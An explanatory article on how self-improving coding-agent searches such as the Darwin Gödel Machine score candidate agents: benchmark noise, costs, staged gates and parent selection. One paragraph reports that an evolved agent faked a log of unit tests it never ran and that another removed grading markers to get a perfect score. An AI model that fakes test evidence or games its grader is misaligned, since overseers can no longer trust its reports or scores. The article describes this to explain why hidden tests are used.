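# Staged and multi-fidelity evaluation of candidate agents in self-improving search

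## What does a self-improving agent search measure when it scores a variant?

In a self-improving agent search, AI agents rewrite their own code, and the search scores each rewrite on a benchmark (a fixed collection of test tasks) to judge whether it helped. Each agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model open files, run commands and try again when something fails. The searches described here change only the scaffold, so any gain has to come from using the same model better.

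The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. It would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a working coding agent, where even a tool that looks useful may make the model using it perform worse. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing, which leaves the test score as the only evidence that a change helped. Much of the later work follows the design of the paper's system, the DGM.

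### The loop

The DGM starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive, the stored set of agents produced so far.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code. The result is a child, or candidate.
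3. The search runs the candidate on benchmark tasks and records the share it solves.
4. If the candidate compiles and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the search throws it away.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds, with one new candidate per round. The changes were ones a human engineer might try. The starting agent could only view or replace whole files, but a descendant could view selected lines and replace a given string. Other descendants made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The agents could not edit the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive.

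### The two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each built from an issue (usually a bug report) that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the grading. Each task has two groups of automated tests, which the agent never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second group pass both before and after a correct fix, and catch damage to the rest of the project. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so each task run (one candidate attempting one task once) is scored as either solved or unsolved, with no partial credit.

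Polyglot is smaller and more varied. It has 225 hard exercises from the teaching site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Unit tests again determine whether a solution passes. Under the usual rules, described in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails sees the test errors and gets a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and showed no test results, so their Polyglot scores can't be compared directly with leaderboard scores.

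The score is much more reliable because the tests run outside the agent's control. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's company account of the same project, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passing unit tests it had never run. A fake log doesn't affect a grade that comes from hidden tests. In a side experiment, the grade did depend on markers in the agent's own output, and one candidate earned a perfect score by removing them.

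The strongest models of late 2026 nearly saturate SWE-bench Verified. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all using the same minimal scaffold, whose only tool is a command line. Vals AI has since stopped running new models on the benchmark. For Polyglot, the aggregator page LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* lists GPT-5 first at 88.0%, but it covers only 22 models and GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer models would presumably do better. The DGM's scores were much lower, rising from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its frozen model.

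A score of 97% on SWE-bench Verified is a little odd, because many of the benchmark's tasks appear to be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. OpenAI judged 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks, to have material flaws, such as tests that require a function name the issue never mentions. That is at least 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5 to 10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Yet an agent that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps the flaws were less serious than OpenAI thought, but its own evidence suggests another explanation. Every frontier model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. In a search with a frozen model, memorised answers raise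 the scores of both parent and child, which leaves less room for a better scaffold to improve the score.

### A score is an estimate

Suppose a candidate solves 30 of 60 tasks. Its measured solve rate is 50%. Its true solve rate, over the whole supply of tasks of this sort and over endless repeats, is some other number nearby. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool, which makes ordinary sampling theory apply. One pass-or-fail result with success probability p has variance p(1−p). Averaging n independent results divides that variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

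SE = √( p(1−p) / n )

The standard error is largest at p = 0.5, where it is about 16 percentage points for 10 tasks, 6.5 for 60, 3.5 for 200 and 2.2 for all 500. Halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The formula holds up reasonably well on real data. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly scored 129 public SWE-bench Verified submissions on 40 of the 500 tasks, drawn at random, and found a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The formula gives 7.9 at p = 0.5. The expected figure is somewhat lower for submissions that solve more or fewer than half the tasks, and a little lower again because the pool has only 500 tasks. When Qiu took all 40 tasks from just two of the 12 projects, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, which makes those tasks about as informative as 26 random ones.

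The standard error formula can mislead when n is very small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual error bars are too narrow below a few hundred tasks. In the extreme case, a candidate that solves 10 out of 10 tasks gets an estimated standard error of zero. It is safer to calculate the probability of each score directly. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will solve three or fewer of 10 tasks, or seven or more, about one time in three. Ten tasks also barely distinguish between agents with success rates near 100%. An agent with a true rate of 97% gets a perfect score about 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% does so about 90% of the time.

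### Two kinds of luck

The standard error combines two sources of noise, which Wang (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Their variances add up to the total variance. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, since another 60 tasks might have been easier. Prediction noise comes from the agent, which may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

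Miller works through a convenient case in which the chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average variance within a task is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. On 60 tasks, the choice of tasks contributes a standard error of 3.7 percentage points and randomness in the runs contributes 5.3. Because the squares of these errors add, the total standard error is 6.5 points.

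Agents differ in how much of their total error comes from prediction noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Because the tasks stayed the same, differences between runs of the same configuration reflected only prediction noise. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One of the stronger agents, which used the model Devstral 2, solved 63.5% of tasks on average. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, while the formula gives a total error of about 2.2, so prediction noise made up only about a quarter of the variance. The results for single tasks are consistent with this. The paper's estimates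 are that the agent would solve 49% of tasks on all five of five attempts and 76% at least once, so it would solve about 27% of tasks on some attempts but not others.

Setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run searched a single file and failed to fix the bug, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed it.

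The run-to-run spread can be larger on smaller sets. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations from 0.87 points on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks to 4.00 points on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each figure comes from three runs, so they are rough.

Most searches give every candidate the same tasks, which makes noise from the task draw behave differently from noise between runs. Suppose a 60-task set is easy enough that any agent scores 4 points higher on it than on the full benchmark. A parent with a full-benchmark rate of 44% then scores 48%, and a child with a rate of 49% scores 53%. The extra 4 points cancel out of the comparison, so the 5-point gap is correct, but both scores are too high as estimates of full-benchmark performance. Rerunning the same 60 tasks a hundred times would not expose this error, which is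 Wang's objection to error bars that come only from repeated runs. Testing a larger share of the benchmark does help. With 60 of 500 tasks, 88% of the task-draw variance remains in a claim about the 500; with 200 tasks, 60% remains; with all 500, none.

The task-draw error cancels completely only when the rewrite helps equally across tasks. Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, by the programmer Simon Willison's count. A new tool that suits Django will look better or worse depending on how many Django tasks are in the subset, which makes the measured gap between parent and child inaccurate too. This may be a minor problem for closely related agents. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting checkpoint and found that the task-draw error in their difference was about a sixth of the prediction error. Those models were retrained, not given rewritten scaffolds,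 so the figure is only suggestive for a parent and its child.

Prediction noise does not cancel in a comparison, because each candidate's score has its own. In Miller's evenly spread case, if a parent and child find exactly the same tasks hard, the difference between their scores on 60 shared tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A child that is truly 5 points better would then score no higher than its parent roughly one time in four.

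### What the score is for

How much any of this hurts depends on what the search does with the number, and it does three different things with it.

The search uses the score to choose parents. In the DGM, a candidate's chance of selection rises roughly in proportion to its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Noise has a limited effect on this choice. If a candidate with a true success rate of 50% scores one standard error low on 60 tasks, at 43.5%, its selection weight falls by about an eighth, and no candidate's chance reaches zero. A more serious concern is that the score may be the wrong quantity to use, since a good parent is one that produces good descendants. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that skill at solving coding tasks goes together with skill at self-modification. Their best lineage on SWE-bench passed through two agents that scored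 below their parents.

The search also uses the scores to choose which agent to return at the end. This choice depends only on how the top candidates rank, and because every candidate faced the same tasks, an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks has little effect on that ranking. But picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, so the winning score tends to be too high.

The third use is reporting progress, as in "from 20% to 50%". Readers take such a figure to describe the whole benchmark, or coding in general, so both kinds of noise count in full. Noise of this size can't explain a 30-point gain, but it could explain the smaller gains from single steps in the search. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement reliably (80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level) takes about nine full runs of each agent at the median noise they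 measured, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Nine runs over 500 tasks is 4,500 task runs for one candidate, or 360,000 for the 80 candidates of a DGM search.

No search tests on that scale, and doing so would add little for most candidates, since a few tasks are enough to identify one that can barely edit a file. Testing on fewer tasks raises the question of fidelity, or how closely a smaller measurement, such as a score on ten tasks, approximates the full one. Searches commonly use staged evaluation, scoring each candidate on a small task set first and on larger sets only if it passes. The DGM does this on SWE-bench with sets of 10, 60 and 200 tasks.

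## Where does the money in one run go?

Most of the money in an agent search goes to testing. A parent agent writes each child in one coding session. The child then attempts at least 10 benchmark tasks, and often 60, each in its own coding session. In the DGM, writing a child is much like attempting a benchmark task, because the parent receives the proposed feature worded as a GitHub issue, in the style of SWE-bench. Testing a child on 60 tasks should therefore cost about 60 times as much as writing it.

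Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $350, or $5.83 per task. If writing a child agent costs the same as running one task, writing all 80 costs about $470, or 2% of the $22,000 they estimate for the whole SWE-bench run. The true share is probably higher, since OpenAI's o1 model also has to read the parent's logs and propose each feature, but it would have to be many times higher to match the cost of testing.

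### The DGM's bill, rebuilt

The $22,000 comes without a breakdown by stage, but the other published figures allow a rough one. All 80 children attempt 10 tasks. The 51.3% that can still edit code, or 41 children, attempt 50 more, and a few of the strongest go on to another 140. Pricing every task run at the average of $5.83 gives this estimate:

| Item | Task runs | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
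| First 10 tasks, all 80 children | 800 | $4,700 |
| Next 50 tasks, 41 working children | 2,050 | $12,000 |
| Everything else | – | $5,300 |
| Whole run, as reported | – | $22,000 |

"Everything else" has to cover writing the children, testing the starting agent and all the 140-task extensions. One extension costs about $820, so the run can include at most six. More than half the bill comes from the middle stage, where the search tests every working child on the same 50 tasks.

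The 39 broken children cost about $2,300 in total. Testing each of them on the next 50 tasks would have added $11,400. The search saved more by not testing the working children any further. Testing all 80 children on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000, and on all 500 tasks about $233,000. Dropping the broken ones after 10 tasks and testing the rest on 200 would still have cost about $50,000.

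The average price of $5.83 per task run probably doesn't fit every child. Zhang and colleagues also ran two baselines, at about $10,000 each. In one, the original agent wrote every child. The other kept no archive and always modified the latest working version. In each baseline, only 26 of the 80 children (32.5%) could still edit code. At the average price, the first two stages alone would have cost $12,250 per baseline, more than the reported $10,000.

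Broken agents may be cheaper to run. If the 26 working children cost the full price for their 60 tasks, they account for $9,100. That leaves $900 for the broken agents' 540 task runs, or $1.67 each, which is plausible for an agent that crashes or stops early. The baselines' working agents may also have been cheaper, since they were weaker, and stronger agents tend to cost more to run. With broken agents at $1.67 per task run, the DGM's own bill could cover up to eight extensions.

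Each search produced the same number of children, but the DGM spent more than twice as much money as the baselines. It reached 50.0%, against 39.0% for the first baseline and 23.0% for the second. Part of the extra cost arose because the DGM broke fewer children and so had more to test. Zhang and colleagues argue that an expensive method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheap one that stalls, and the first baseline's gains did taper off early. But they did not run either baseline until it had spent $22,000, so part of the DGM's lead could be due to its higher spending.

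### What other searches cost

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, describe a search in which two parents at a time share their logs and code changes. They compared it with their own version of the DGM, using about the same number of agents in each. They estimate that each method cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, and say benchmark evaluation was the main cost in both.

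Their prices allow a similar check. The SWE-bench search produced 60 agents, the first 40 with Claude Haiku 4.5 at $120 per 60 tasks and the last 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $370. If every agent had attempted 60 tasks, the bill would have been $12,200. The plan was also to run the top two agents on the full 500 tasks, which would add at least $5,400 and bring the total to at least $17,600. The total comes down to $13,000 only if roughly half the agents dropped out after the first 10 tasks, much as in the DGM. In that case, the full tests of the top two agents took about two fifths of the budget.

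The spending produced an agent that scored 71.0%, compared with 56.7% for the DGM agent. The two scores may come from different task sets. No whole number of tasks out of 500 gives 56.7%, but 34 out of 60 does, so the DGM agent's score probably comes from the 60-task set.

A much smaller figure, about $5,000, comes from *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026). It covers the paper's experimental results "including all three methods", meaning the HGM, the DGM and an earlier system called SICA, so it is not the price of one HGM run. The paper compares the three methods on two benchmarks, with up to 800 task runs for each method on each benchmark. SICA broke down after 360 runs on SWE-bench, so the comparison used about 4,360 task runs. If the $5,000 paid only for these, each task run cost about $1.15, including the cost of writing the agents. If it also paid for a much longer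 search of 8,000 task runs that the paper reports, the cost per task run falls to about 40 cents.

Either way, a task run cost far less than the DGM's $5.83, presumably mainly because of the models. On SWE-bench, Wang, Piękos and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the tests. The $5,000 is therefore poor evidence that the HGM's search method is cheaper than the DGM's. The DGM ran on the same cheap models in that comparison.

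Searches for question-answering agents are even cheaper. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) say that evaluating one such scaffold typically costs $1 to $10. They cite a run of ADAS, an earlier such search, that cost $300 for what they estimate to be 50 scaffolds. The whole run cost less than the DGM spent on testing a single working child. Even at these prices, they say designing a scaffold costs almost nothing compared with evaluating it.

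Polyglot may be an exception. Running 60 Polyglot tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini cost the DGM only $5, so testing all 80 children on 60 tasks each would cost at most $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the children, which cost about $470 if each took as much work as a SWE-bench task. When writing the children costs more than testing them, staged testing can save very little.

Dollar totals are harder to find for the newest systems. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports tokens instead, counting each output token as five input tokens because output costs more. Its system builds on the HGM and adds code reviewers that improve alongside the coding agents. On Polyglot, it found its best agents with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than a version with a fixed evaluator. The paper matches its main comparisons by tokens, which is fairer than matching by the number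 of agents or task runs because task runs differ in cost.

### Cheaper models and longer tasks

A SWE-bench task cost the DGM 70 times as much as a Polyglot task, but the two benchmarks used different models. Prices from Weng and colleagues let us separate the effect of the model from that of the benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both, 60 tasks cost $370 on SWE-bench and $60 on Polyglot, a factor of about 6. On Polyglot, Sonnet 4.5 cost 12 times as much as o3-mini had cost the DGM. The two factors multiply to about 74, close to the original 70. The scaffolds were different, so the agreement is partly luck, but the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the choice of benchmark.

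Newer models aren't always cheaper. Sonnet 4.5 cost $6.17 per SWE-bench task, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $5.83. The saving comes from moving down a tier, since Haiku 4.5 cost about a third as much as Sonnet 4.5. If Weng and colleagues had used Sonnet throughout, testing every agent on 60 tasks would have cost $22,200 instead of $12,200.

Searches often use a strong model to write agents and a cheap one to test them. The HGM did this on both benchmarks, and the DGM did it on Polyglot. Iacob and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for both jobs on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, but set it to reason at length when rewriting agents and only briefly when attempting tasks. Spending more on each rewrite makes financial sense because the search writes each child only once.

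The risk is that the search finds improvements that help only the cheap model. The DGM's best Polyglot agent raised o3-mini's score from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Almost all of that gain disappeared when other models ran in the same scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. The SWE-bench agent, which the search had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, transferred much better. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% on 200 tasks.

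The DeepSWE results show a milder version of the problem. At low reasoning effort, the setting used in the search, the Red Queen agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra in a standard minimal scaffold, a gain of 13.3 points. At high effort the scores were 85.7% and 83.0%, a gain of only 2.7 points. The agent from the fixed-evaluator search gained 6.2 points at low effort but was 0.9 points behind the standard scaffold at high effort. Differences of a point or two may well be noise, but both agents did worse relative to the standard scaffold at high effort. A low-effort search may partly be finding ways to make the model do what it would have done anyway with more time to think.

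The split in spending between writing agents and testing them can change with the kind of task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM beyond coding to tasks such as reviewing papers and grading mathematical solutions. Its starting agent answers each task with a single model call, while the part that rewrites the agent uses tools and can inspect the whole codebase. Testing on such tasks should be much cheaper relative to writing, at least until the search makes the task-solving part more elaborate.

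Longer tasks raise the cost of a search and also make it slower. EdgeBench is a benchmark that includes long strategy and exploration games, and one study, described below, gave each attempt 12 hours. If a search had the DGM's first two stages, with 2,850 task runs, and each run took 12 hours, doing them one after another would take almost four years. To finish in two weeks, the search would have to keep about a hundred going at once. The cost depends on how many tokens an agent uses, but even at $50 per task run, those two stages would cost about $140,000.

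### What else the same money could buy

The DGM's $22,000 would pay for about 3,770 task runs by an agent at the average price, enough for seven attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. A fair test of a search therefore has to compare it with simpler ways of spending the same budget, and two studies from 2026 do this.

Gideoni and colleagues tested two simple baselines that generate many programs without most of the components of an evolutionary search. The first gives a model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. The second works in rounds, showing the model a few randomly chosen programs that ran successfully in the previous round. Neither deliberately selects the best programs to build on. The researchers compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary search with tens of settings, on nine mathematical problems such as packing circles into a square. Each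 method had $20 to spend per problem.

The first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. Both baselines were also faster, taking 1 to 3 hours per problem compared with about 10 for ShinkaEvolve. Cost limited the comparison to one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so these counts could easily change with more runs. The problems are also searches for mathematical constructions, whose scores contain little or no noise, so the results may not apply to evolving a coding agent.

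A second experiment in the same paper is closer to agent search. The methods designed scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. The simple baseline evaluated 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve about 60, and ADAS up to 90. On the test questions, every scaffold chosen in the ordinary way did worse than majority voting, which needs no search. Voting asks the model the same question 5 or 10 times and takes the most common answer. The scaffolds were allowed at least as many model calls, up to 10 per question. But voting suits AIME unusually well, because every answer is a single number. It is much harder to use on bug fixes, because two correct fixes may have hardly a line in common.

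Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the same question on coding agents. "Harness" is another word for scaffold. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks to complete from a command line, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from a scaffold with only a shell tool and had a budget of five attempts per task:

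- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution tries five successive versions of a shared scaffold, each on every task.
- Harness scaling rewrites the scaffold separately for each task between attempts.

They ran each method twice, once without access to the test results and once with the results used both as feedback and to pick the winning attempt. The figures below are averages over the three models.

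| Method | Solved, without test results | Solved in at least one of five attempts, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution came last of the four methods in both settings. Without test results it did slightly worse than leaving the scaffold alone. The budget counts attempts at tasks and appears to exclude the work of reading logs and rewriting the scaffold. Including that work would make harness evolution look even worse.

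However, repeated sampling costs money on every new task, while a search is a one-time expense that produces a scaffold anyone can reuse. At the DGM's prices, making five attempts instead of one adds about $23 per task. A $22,000 search would therefore pay for itself after about 940 tasks, if the new scaffold did as well in one attempt as the old one did in five and cost no more to run. Hidden tests are also unavailable for most real work, so the right-hand column overstates how well every method would do there.

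This reply holds only if the improvement carries over to new tasks, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues also tested. They evolved a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

That result is discouraging, but the evidence is weak. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, randomness in the runs alone gives the average change a standard error of about 4 points, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as in Miller's example, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points. The search was also very short, with five versions of the scaffold compared with the DGM's 80 children, and it started from agents that already solved most of the tasks. At least some of what a longer search finds does carry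 over to a new benchmark, since the DGM's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which its search had never used, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that a better scaffold could add little on Terminal-Bench, so they tried games instead. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules by playing, they compared sequential refinement with harness scaling, which lets the agent rewrite its memory, skills and tools. With 2,000 actions per game, harness scaling raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On five EdgeBench games, with 12 hours per attempt, scores rose less, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

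In these experiments the agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time, and its score was the best it reached along the way. This avoided the cost of testing dozens of candidates on a shared set of tasks, but it didn't produce a general-purpose agent. The budgets were equal in actions or hours, but the dollar costs may have differed.

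## How do small task subsets act as gates before larger runs?

A gate is a rule for deciding whether a candidate moves from a small test to a larger one. The DGM applies two gates on SWE-bench. The first, after 10 tasks, filters out agents that have broken themselves. The second, after 60 tasks, selects the few agents whose scores are worth measuring more carefully.

| Total tasks | New tasks | Source of the new tasks | Who attempts them |
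|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Django | Every child |
| 60 | 50 | 25 Django, 25 Sphinx | Children that can still edit code |
| 200 | 140 | 118 Django, 22 Astropy | Children that score over 40% on the 60 and rank in the archive's top two |

Wrongly failing an agent after 10 tasks does more harm than wrongly failing it after 60, because the search permanently discards agents that fail the first check. An agent that fails after 60 tasks stays in the archive with its 60-task score and can still become a parent.

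### Ten tasks to find broken agents

Zhang and colleagues use the 10 tasks to check that a child can still edit a codebase, but they give no numeric pass mark. Weng and colleagues, who modelled their stages on the DGM's, drop an agent if it fails to compile or solves none of the 10 tasks.

Ten tasks are enough to screen out broken agents. A broken agent solves nothing however many tasks it gets, so the only error is to reject a working agent that fails all 10 by chance. For an agent with a true solve rate of p, the probability of this is (1−p)^10. That is 11% at a solve rate of 20%, the score of the DGM's starting agent, and 0.1% at 50%.

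The 10-task gate removed 39 of the DGM's 80 children. If all 80 had worked and solved 20% of tasks, a rule like that of Weng and colleagues would have removed only about nine, so most of the 39 were probably broken. With a stronger model, the same check needs fewer tasks, because an agent that solves 70% of tasks will fail four in a row less than 1% of the time.

The DGM's rule for Polyglot is much stricter. A child has to solve more than 40% of its 10 tasks, which means at least five, before it attempts the other 50. The starting agent solves 14.2% of the full benchmark. If the 10 tasks were typical, an agent at that level would pass less than 1% of the time, and the best agent the search found, at 30.7%, would pass only about 16% of the time. The 10 tasks may be easier than average. If they aren't, the gate rejected many agents as good as the eventual winner. It also saved only about $4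 per child.

### Which tasks are in the subsets

The 10 SWE-bench tasks all come from Django, a Python web framework. The next 50 are SWE-bench Verified Mini, a subset that Marius Hobbhahn published in 2025. Weng and colleagues describe it as having a similar spread of difficulty and pass rates to the full benchmark, but it draws on only two of the full benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the documentation generator Sphinx.

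The last 140 tasks are in nearly alphabetical order, with 22 from the astronomy library Astropy followed by 118 from Django. It looks as if someone worked down the benchmark's task list and stopped at 140. Django's share therefore grows each time the set is enlarged beyond the first 60. Django makes up 46% of SWE-bench Verified, 58% of the 60 tasks and 76.5% of the 200. Epoch AI puts its share of the original 2,294-task SWE-bench at 37%. Nine of the 12 projects never appear.

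Using few projects has a practical advantage. Epoch AI points out that two Django issues from about the same time need almost the same supporting software, so their test environments can share most of their files. But tasks from few projects provide less information than the same number of random tasks. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects are about as informative as 26 random ones, which suggests that the DGM's 60 are as informative as at most 39 random ones. Polyglot's 10 tasks avoid this problem because they include all six of the benchmark's languages.

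OpenHands, a hand-designed open-source coding agent, solved 53.0% of the full benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 51.0% of the DGM's 200 tasks, which suggests that the subset is not unusually easy or hard overall. But it could still favour changes that suit Django. Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this by telling the model that proposes features to avoid anything specific to one repository.

### How often luck decides the 40% gate

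To score over 40% on 60 tasks, an agent has to solve at least 25. If each task is an independent draw with success probability p, the chance of passing is a sum of binomial probabilities:

P(pass) = Σ C(60, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(60−k), for k from 25 to 60

| True solve rate | Chance of scoring over 40% |
|---|---|
| 30% | 4% |
| 35% | 17% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 45% | 74% |
| 50% | 92% |

The rule separates a 30% agent from a 50% agent fairly well, but it is poor at telling 40% from 45%, and one in four agents at 45% would miss the cut. Zhang and colleagues call the threshold a heuristic and based it on the noise in preliminary runs. If "true solve rate" means the rate on these particular 60 tasks, the real gate separates agents somewhat better than the table shows, because the only remaining noise is the randomness of the agent's runs.

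The threshold matters mainly early in the search. Once two agents in the archive have scored well above 40%, a child has to beat at least one of them to reach the top two. If the second-best agent has solved 30 of the 60 tasks, a child needs to solve 31. A child with a true solve rate of 45% will do so about 18% of the time, one at 50% about 45%, and one at 55% about 74%. Out of ten children at 45%, one or two will probably qualify. The DGM's budget allowed at most eight of the 140-task extensions among 41 working children, so the ranking rule must have kept many children from getting one.

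The extension then partly corrects the score of an agent that got through by luck. An agent with a true rate of 45% might solve 33 of the first 60 tasks, or 55%. If it then solves 45% of the next 140, its total is 96 out of 200, or 48%, which reduces the overestimate from 10 points to 3. Some overestimate remains because the first 60 tasks still count. Scoring the agent on the 140 new tasks alone would remove this bias. The standard error would rise only from 3.5 to 4.2 points, though the score would then come almost entirely from Django.

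### How noise reaches the choice of parents

The DGM gives each agent in the archive a weight and draws parents at random in proportion to the weights:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve, which is steepest in absolute terms at a score of 50%. For an agent without children, the weight is 0.05 at a score of 20%, 0.27 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%, so such an agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent at 50% as at 20%.

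The curve magnifies the effect of luck on an agent's weight. If an agent with a true success rate of 40% solves four more tasks than expected out of 60, its score is 46.7% and its weight rises by about half, from 0.27 to 0.42. Luck at least this good happens about 18% of the time. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, a score one standard error too low reduces its weight by nearly a third, compared with an eighth if weights were proportional to scores.

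The second factor limits the effect of a lucky score. Once the lucky 40% agent has one working child, its weight halves to 0.21, which is less than the 0.27 of an equally good agent with an accurate score and no children. So a lucky score tends to give an agent only one or two extra turns as a parent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a greedy version of the DGM, which removes the randomness by always modifying the agent with the best score. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, compared with 50.0% and 38.0% for the normal version. The Polyglot difference is unlikely to be chance alone, because three normal runs on that benchmark averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the greedy version's lower scores to the loss of weaker agents as stepping stones. Noise could also contribute, since a greedy search that overrates an agent keeps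 modifying it until one of its children scores higher.

Even a perfectly accurate ranking of parents may be less useful than it seems. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), four search methods each supplied one parent to a common pool, and eight passes over held-out tasks determined which parent was best. The gain from modifying the best parent varied widely across the four settings. On general tasks, it was −2.0 points when the search could edit the agent's source code and +19.6 when it could edit only the outer layer. On coding tasks, the gains were +4.0 and +1.5, respectively.

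Another weakness of the sigmoid is that it distinguishes less between agents as they improve. With its midpoint fixed at 50%, it gives weights of 0.95 and 0.98 to agents that score 80% and 90%, so the search hardly prefers the better one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) instead bases the midpoint on the scores of the top three agents, which restores the preference for better agents but also the sensitivity to noise.

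### Scores from different numbers of tasks

The archive compares scores that come from different numbers of tasks. On SWE-bench, some agents have a 60-task score and a few have a 200-task score. On Polyglot, a working agent that fails the 40% gate has attempted only 10 tasks. If it solved four of them, its standard error is about 15 points, compared with about 6 points for an agent that solved 24 of 60. If the sigmoid uses the raw percentages, it gives both agents the same weight.

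*Hyperagents* counts every task an agent never attempted as a failure. An agent that solves four of 10 Polyglot tasks and stops there scores 4 out of 60, or 6.7%. This prevents a lucky score on a few tasks from competing with a full one, but it also makes scores jump at the gate. Suppose a similar agent solves five of the 10, moves on, and solves 30% of the next 50. It scores 20 out of 60, or 33%. Solving one more of the first 10 tasks would therefore give it about 12 times the other agent's weight under the DGM's formula.

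Failing a gate lowers an agent's score more when a search covers several kinds of work at once. In one *Hyperagents* experiment, agents had to predict whether a conference accepted a paper and also design reward functions for training a simulated robot. An agent that failed the small test in either domain got no further testing in either, and scored zero on everything it had not attempted. The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so it would presumably have failed the gate. A child agent with the same formatting fault would have scored close to zero overall, even if it was excellent at robotics.

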